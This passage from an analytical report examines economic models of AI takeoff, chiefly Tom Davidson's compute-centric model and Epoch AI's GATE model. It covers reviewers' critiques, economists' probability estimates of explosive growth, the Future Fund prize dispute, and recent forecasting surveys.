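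He found that the training requirement and the gap affected the length of takeoff more than any other parameters. An economist could therefore accept all of the model's economic equations and still have no opinion on whether takeoff would last two years or twenty. Unexpectedly, if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but makes full automation arrive sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help with research.

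The idea of effective compute relies on the strong assumption that every algorithmic discovery only reduces the computation needed to train AI. This implies that, with enough computing power, researchers could have trained AI to do all cognitive tasks using the ideas of 2020. The model does not allow for the possibility that some abilities require a discovery that no amount of computation can replace.

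Davidson's model doesn't explain investment, the part economists would most expect it to explain. Firms in most economic models invest because they expect a profit, whereas Davidson assumed that spending accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. He judged the rates from semiconductor sales, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. He listed the treatment of investment among the model's limitations, saying it relies on "hacky assumptions". If AI companies failed to capture much of the value they created, investors might not pay for the next training run, and takeoff would be slower.

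### The thin record of reviews

No growth economist's review of the 2023 report has been published. The closest public document is the one set of answers to Davidson's reviewer questionnaire. The answers are unsigned, although the reviewer agreed to be named, and the arguments in them come from machine learning. Trent Kannegieter, encouraged by Davidson, posted another review on the forum LessWrong that gives five arguments for longer timelines. Neither document replaces the detailed reviews that economists wrote of the 2021 report.

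The anonymous review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, still matters because it examines the parts that economists were least equipped to check. The reviewer objected that Davidson had averaged figures that were lower bounds. If one comparison puts the gap at two or more orders of magnitude and another at five or more, the gap is at least five, not three and a half. The reviewer also thought some bounds might need to be added together, because language tasks seemed to span at least four orders and tasks learned by trial and error might need another four. By Davidson's simple calculation, a gap of five orders would take 10 years to cross and a gap of eight about 17. This criticism seems right, though the reliability of a lower bound from IQ scores depends on the comparison between brains and computers.

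Another objection was that the model could instead underestimate software progress. It assumes that better software multiplies effective compute by the same factor however large the training run is. The reviewer cited evidence that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gains a larger advantage over an older design as computation increases. To match a transformer, the older design needs computation that grows as the 1.18th power of the transformer's. Between 10^24 and 10^36 calculations, the advantage therefore grows by 12 × 0.18, or about 2.2, orders of magnitude, which is about 150-fold. Three more advances of this kind would make Davidson's estimate of software progress too low by a factor of several million. That is a long extrapolation from one comparison, but it shows how much the estimate depends on assuming a constant multiplier.

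The reviewer also wanted the standard version of the model to let AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson had left this out of the main results, though he estimated that it would bring full automation forward by about five years. Developers have since made long reasoning a normal part of their leading systems, so the reviewer was right to ask for its inclusion.

Delays in deployment raised a more theoretical problem, because growth can't approach infinity if inventions take time to spread, as Roodman had recognised in his own model. Davidson partly allowed for delays by narrowing the gap, but the reviewer doubted that this could reproduce their effect near full automation, when the model's growth is fastest.

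Overall, the reviewer expected takeoff to come sooner and go faster than in the report, because of algorithmic advances the model could not represent. But if something like Davidson's model was right, the reviewer thought takeoff might be slower than Davidson calculated, because the gap was probably wider.

### GATE: letting the model choose investment

Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's simulation, released a successor in March 2025 called *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). *GATE* is the best-documented attempt to put the compute-based approach into a conventional economic model. Charles Jones, Korinek and the economist Tyler Cowen gave feedback on it.

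The main change is that an imaginary planner sets investment, which previously accelerated at a chosen moment. The planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and AI research to give people the most valuable consumption over time, so investment depends on what it will yield.

Rapid expansion also becomes expensive. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), adds adjustment costs because chip factories take years to build and need specialised equipment. If *x* is the amount of new computing capacity as a share of the existing stock, each unit costs the following multiple of its normal price:

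((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

Here *a* sets the size of the cost and χ sets how steeply it rises. The paper considers values of χ above 2. With *a* at 1 and χ at 3, adding 10% to the stock costs about 1.1 times the normal price per unit, doubling the stock costs 2.3 times, and quadrupling it in one go costs 7 times.

GATE keeps Davidson's gap in effective compute. Below the gap, AI does a small initial share of tasks. Within it, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share, until AI can do every task. If the initial share were 10% and the gap spanned four tenfold increases, AI would do 55% of tasks after two of them. The model also allows extra computation while running the AI to replace some of the computation used in training. With one plausible setting, using 100 times as much computation to run the AI has the same effect as using ten times as much to train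 it.

Other technology doesn't improve in GATE, so AI cannot speed up general research, an effect that was central to Davidson's 2021 argument. According to the paper, including this effect would often produce hyperbolic growth, which would make consumption infinite and the planner's problem very hard to solve. Growth in GATE comes instead from building enormous numbers of digital workers.

### What the planner did

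With the model's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI called that outcome extremely unlikely and said the model was meant to offer qualitative lessons. One lesson was that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated about 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% usually required automating 50–70% of them. Even with three added obstacles (incomplete rewards for research, uncertain investors and workers who could not change jobs), growth reached 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

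The investment figures are even further from reality. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year and bringing full automation forward by even one year could be worth tens of trillions. Actual investment was nowhere near that level, and adding investor uncertainty and incomplete rewards for research to the model lowered the figure only to about 15% of output. Epoch AI could not identify the main reason for the difference. It inferred that the world might be investing too little, but acknowledged that the model might be wrong in ways investors could see.

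This result is awkward for the compute-based approach. Davidson's assumptions about investment had no theory behind them, but they were fairly cautious, letting spending on the largest training run rise to no more than about 1% of world output. Deriving investment from its expected return answered the economists' natural objection but made the model less realistic, even with the adjustment costs. A likely reason is that the planner normally knows in advance how much computation will automate every task, whereas real investors have to guess and may doubt that full automation is possible.

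### Economists on GATE

The economist Ben Golub, who mostly studies networks, wrote a long review that Epoch AI published. He called the model an impressive achievement and expected its treatment of technical progress to become a benchmark. He particularly liked the distinction between hardware research, which improves only new chips, and software research, which improves every chip already installed. To his knowledge, no such model had included this distinction before, and it matters for deciding when to invest. He also praised the model for including physical limits and bottlenecks, which he thought technology leaders often ignored. He could imagine a leading economics journal publishing the paper after revisions.

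His only substantial disagreement was with treating AI as labour that people can accumulate. Copies of an AI system start and stop as needed, while the algorithm and the computer it runs on last. Korinek had raised a similar doubt about Davidson's 2021 draft. Describing AI as algorithms and computers instead of labour would not change the growth equations, but it would draw attention to what people must build.

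Golub thought the fixed relationship between tasks was a more serious limitation. In GATE, a single fixed number sets how much a shortage of human work holds back the rest of the work. He cited work by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs on how this relationship might evolve. AI that handles routine work makes experienced professionals more valuable, but better AI might later supervise or replace them. He suspected that many of the model's conclusions would not hold if the number changed over time or differed between industries.

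He accepted the planner as a reasonable starting point, and noted that under ideal conditions markets would make the same choices, except that they would not account for the benefits research brings to others. But he wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and the harms of AI. Companies might invest too little because competitors copy their discoveries, or too much because they ignore risks such as losing control of weapons. He also asked for a clearer explanation of why a larger model should be cheaper to run on a given task, when the largest models usually cost the most per word.

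The economists Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin of Boston University were more critical in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin). They focused on the curve that relates computation to automation, which they considered more or less made up. Narrowing the range of computation over which automation happens delayed the boom by a year, and nobody knows how wide that range should be. Benzell entered the most pessimistic requirement the website allowed and still got growth of about 10% in 2030. He argued that a useful planning tool should at least allow for a future without a takeoff.

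Benzell also joked that the initial share of automated tasks came from nowhere. That was unfair, since Epoch AI explains in the technical paper that it chose the share to match current spending on computing. He had a stronger complaint about GATE's use of a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, including trimming hedges and driving a bus. He had no idea how anyone would estimate it. He thought users should choose a low value, because the few tasks that are hard to replace will hold growth back even if most are easy to replace.

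While Epoch AI was developing the model, Benzell had advised it to let users set the saving rate themselves. He thought the planner did little except determine saving, and did that confusingly. Governments can change national saving by running deficits, and full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save differently. Fradkin was more sympathetic and valued the model as a bridge between technologists and economists, because it made each side's assumptions explicit. Benzell agreed, but didn't think it was a practical tool yet.

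Both reviews are more useful on the economics than on the computing. Golub accepted the compute-based account of AI progress as justified by the evidence, while Fradkin doubted that enough computation would guarantee the right algorithm. The technical paper for *GATE* describes limitations that neither reviewer raised. A single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish discoveries that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those that create new ones, and it leaves out shortages of training data.

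The paper also cites research showing that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond roughly 10^28 to 10^31 calculations. If 10^31 were a firm ceiling, meeting Davidson's requirement of 10^36 would take algorithms 100,000 times as efficient as those of 2020. Efficiency would have to double about 17 times, which would take 17 years at one doubling a year or 37 years at Davidson's rate for human researchers. AI could shorten the wait only by speeding up software research, so this feedback would matter even more than in his model.

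In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI described GATE as the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knew of and listed calibrating it with real-world data as further work.

### How to test the feedback

The most direct test of both models is whether progress at AI companies speeds up as AI takes over more of their research. Davidson's formula suggests that the effect should be modest at first. Suppose AI does 12% of a company's research tasks alone and the rest still need a person. Research output would rise by 14% if AI merely kept pace with people, and by 47% with unlimited AI. The true increase could be higher because AI might also help people with the remaining tasks. An increase near 14% would be hard to see in measures of AI capability, especially while spending on computation was also rising.

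If such a company's progress stayed steady, AI might still be contributing by making up for ideas getting harder to find. Steady progress would be evidence against a strong feedback loop having already begun, but not against Davidson's model, in which most of the acceleration comes after AI has taken over most research tasks. A better test would track progress per unit of computation as the share of work that needs a person falls. If that share dropped from 88% to 25% and progress still didn't speed up, either research would have become much harder or the remaining human tasks would be a tighter bottleneck than Davidson assumed.

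## How likely the reviewers thought explosive growth was

The economists' published judgments are about Davidson's 2021 forecast of explosive growth, not his later estimate of takeoff speed. Of the academic economists whose reviews took a position, Vollrath gave two probabilities, while Benjamin Jones, Gaggl and Korinek gave their views in words. Each judged the likelihood of a slightly different event.

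### The economists' verdicts

Davidson asked Vollrath for an "unavoidably speculative" probability of explosive growth if people developed AI that could replace humans in every task. Vollrath answered "Like 0% low" for gross world product (GWP) and guessed about 20% for productivity. His GWP estimate was lower because he thought people would respond to soaring productivity by working less and buying things that hardly improve. His productivity estimate was no higher partly because he thought people overestimate how many products AI could improve.

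Vollrath gave these figures before his email exchange with Davidson. In that exchange, he made concessions about health research and the limits of productivity that are hard to reconcile with a probability of zero, but he did not give a new estimate.

Benjamin Jones declined to give a probability. He called 30% growth in income per person in the United States and other leading economies "very unlikely" and thought Davidson's odds were substantially higher than his own intuitions suggested, though he added that he might be wrong. He later found a decade of such growth more plausible than generations of it, which doesn't mean he thought it likely.

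Gaggl was the most favourable of the four. He found Davidson's assessment quite reasonable and agreed that there was a "positive probability" of AI-driven explosive growth, at least for some time. Taken literally, the phrase means only that the probability is above zero. He also called a few decades of such growth conceivable.

Korinek wanted people to take seriously the possibility of super-exponential growth over "time spans that matter for humans", but he did not tie this to a 30% threshold. Growth that rose from 3% to 6% over a century would be super-exponential without being explosive in Davidson's sense. In one of Korinek's central scenarios, human GDP also stagnates while AI takes off, so he could expect a take-off and still doubt that it would show up in GWP.

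### How Davidson reached his own odds

In the main text of his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He gave more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and more than a one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying the two minimums gives 10%.

His best guess, about 30%, comes from a longer calculation in an appendix. There he counted only growth of GWP per person above 30% a year that lasted more than ten years and began before 2100. He first estimated the chance of a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top-quality person could do remotely. He assumed that it would have to exist by 2080 to leave enough time for growth to build up, and he combined three estimates:

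| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Chance by 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast from the cost of computation, which Davidson lowered | 70% | 50% |
| A survey of AI researchers | 15% | 45% |
| Davidson's earlier work on historical analogies | 15% | 15% |

The weighted average is 44%, which he rounded to 45%. He then gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 27%. He added about one percentage point for explosive growth without such AI, for instance through computer emulations of human brains.

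Davidson wrote that he had done very little research on the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck. Jones and Vollrath spent most of their reviews on obstacles of this general kind, so they were questioning one of the least developed steps in his calculation. That step could be wrong in either direction. Davidson said that if he had estimated the 60% figure directly, he would have chosen about 75%.

Explosive growth was not his likeliest outcome. He gave about 40% to growth in income per person slowing below 1.5% a year, 25% to growth staying near its recent range, and 8% to a long period of growth between 5% and 30%. (The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100%.)

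### Why the verdicts cannot be averaged

The average of Vollrath's 0% and Davidson's 30% is 15%, but neither of them was asked a question to which 15% would be the answer. Vollrath assumed that the necessary AI already existed, while Davidson's 30% includes the chance that it never arrives. The other verdicts differ in further ways:

| Reviewer or author | Verdict | Assumes advanced AI? | What grows | For how long |
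|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vollrath | About 0% | Yes | GWP | Not specified |
| Vollrath | About 20% | Yes | Productivity | Not specified |
| Jones | Very unlikely | No | Income per person in leading economies | Not specified at first |
| Jones | More plausible | No | The same | About a decade |
| Gaggl | Above zero | Partly | GWP per person | A few decades |
| Korinek | Worth taking seriously | Partly | Output, at a rising rate | Spans that matter to people |
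| Davidson | More than 10% | No | GWP | Not specified |
| Davidson | About 30% | No | GWP per person | More than ten years |
| Davidson | About 60% | Yes | GWP per person | More than ten years |

Davidson's forecast runs to 2100, and Jones was responding to that date. Vollrath, Gaggl and Korinek gave their verdicts without specifying a date.

Vollrath's figures are best compared with Davidson's 60%, since both men assumed that the AI existed. Putting Vollrath's figures into Davidson's calculation, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives:

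| Chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 60% (Davidson) | 28% |
| 20% (Vollrath, for productivity) | 10% |
| 0% (Vollrath, for GWP) | 1% |

The match is imperfect, because Vollrath's AI can do physical work from the start, while Davidson's virtual worker would first have to develop the robots. Still, the table separates disagreement about whether such AI will arrive from disagreement about how it would affect growth, which an average would combine. Someone who thought such AI was 90% likely by 2080, twice Davidson's figure, would get about 18% for explosive productivity growth while accepting everything in Vollrath's review. Their probability of explosive GWP growth would stay near zero.

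Jones's verdict does not fit in the table because it includes his doubts about whether the AI would arrive. He did not say how much of his "very unlikely" came from those doubts and how much from bottlenecks.

### The dispute over how to read the reviews

The argument about whether the reviews were negative arose from a prize competition. The Future Fund, a grantmaker that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Beckstead later added to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the prizes would probably never be paid, because FTX had gone bankrupt and the fund's staff had resigned.

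A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that experts would be more willing to enter if the fund explained why earlier criticism had not changed its views. The critic counted two of the five reviewers of the explosive-growth report's final version as finding little to disagree with: Aschenbrenner, who worked at the Future Fund, and Ege Erdil, a forecaster who later co-wrote Epoch AI's paper on explosive growth. Neither was an academic economist. The other three were, and the critic classed Jones and Vollrath as strongly negative and Gaggl as doubtful only about how long explosive growth could last.

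Davidson accepted that Jones and Vollrath gave much lower odds than he did, but thought their reviews were more positive overall. He also said he had published a reply to each review explaining why he still disagreed. Another commenter called the criticisms weak because Jones had appealed to his intuitions and Vollrath had admitted that AI might create new products people wanted. That was unfair to Jones, who followed the remark about intuitions with several pages of reasons.

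The critic's test was whether someone who agreed with a review would still use the report as the funders did. By that test, Vollrath's review is less negative than it looks. He gave a 20% chance that productivity would grow by 30% a year if AI could do every job, which is high enough to justify preparing for such growth. That estimate also bears more directly on whether AI might transform the world than his 0% for GWP. Someone could therefore accept all of Vollrath's review and still fund work on AI risk. Jones's review is less useful to a funder, because he rejected the high odds without giving lower ones.

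### What other economists expect

Growth experts surveyed in 2018 gave explosive growth low odds, and their mean forecast was 2.1% a year. Davidson called those odds the conventional side's most compelling evidence against explosive growth. But he had doubts about the experts' specialisation and the information they received, and he noted that nobody had asked them about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

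The question was also about average growth, which can stay fairly low even if growth is explosive for a short time. If income grew by 30% a year for ten years and by 2% for the other 70, the average would be 5.1%. The survey's organiser fitted a normal curve to the answers, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. On that curve, the chance of an average of at least 5.1% is about 0.3%. The experts' answers therefore imply that even a decade of explosive growth is very unlikely, though they may have been overconfident, as people often are when they forecast distant events.

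In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) dealt with some of these problems by describing possible AI systems to economists and asking what would follow. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected usable answers from 69 economists, most of whom studied AI, growth or technology. Participants took about eight hours on average and earned $100 an hour. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and Trammell, one of Davidson's reviewers, co-wrote it.

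The economists forecast average growth of American GDP over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They did so first without conditions and then for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues reminded participants that regulation or social norms might still delay its use. The median forecasts for the five years to 2050 were:

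| Group | No condition | Rapid AI progress | Range for rapid progress (10th–90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Forecasters with a record of high accuracy | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They might think it more likely now, because AI has advanced considerably since they answered. That alone would not bring their growth forecasts close to Davidson's, because even in the rapid scenario, their combined forecasts put the chance of growth above 8.4% at only 10%. They pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expected an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

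Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Vollrath and Davidson also disagree about its effects. Assuming such AI exists, Vollrath puts the probability of explosive growth in gross world product (GWP) at 0%, and Davidson puts it at 60%.

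The survey still does not give the economists' odds of explosive growth as Davidson defined it. It covers one country and ends in 2050, so a boom in the 2060s would not count. The published distributions also group together all growth above 10%, so they don't distinguish 11% from 30%. And AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most tasks, while Vollrath and Davidson were considering AI that could do all of them, a difference that could matter most to an economist who believes in bottlenecks.

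Other recent polls used vaguer questions. In 2025 the Clark Center asked leading American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that it would help productivity but were unsure how much. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, in which 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI within ten years. The 151 American business economists in NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) were also optimistic about productivity, but were paying more attention to the financial risks of borrowing to build AI infrastructure. A "significant" gain could mean half a percentage point a year, so an economist could expect one and still think 30% growth absurd.

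### Later statements by the reviewers

None of the four academic economists appears to have published a revised probability. Two of them, Jones and Korinek, discussed the subject again in interviews for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. Jones remained sceptical of 30% growth but acknowledged that robots with the physical and mental abilities of people could bring "really rapid growth and higher standards of living". Korinek expected that if AI became very advanced, much of the growth would come from better quality and new goods. He called the subject "extremely speculative", which may explain why he has not given a number.

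Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and his co-author Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. That is close to Davidson's 60% on a similar condition, which is unsurprising because Erdil had found little to disagree with in his review.

Davidson's view of the timing has changed more. In 2021 he estimated about a 45% chance that a virtual worker would arrive by 2080. Understanding AI reported that by the time of the interviews he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. If he still thought such AI had a 60% chance of causing explosive growth, the possibility of its arriving by 2040 would alone give the 30% chance of explosive growth he originally estimated, and any chance of its arriving later would raise the total.
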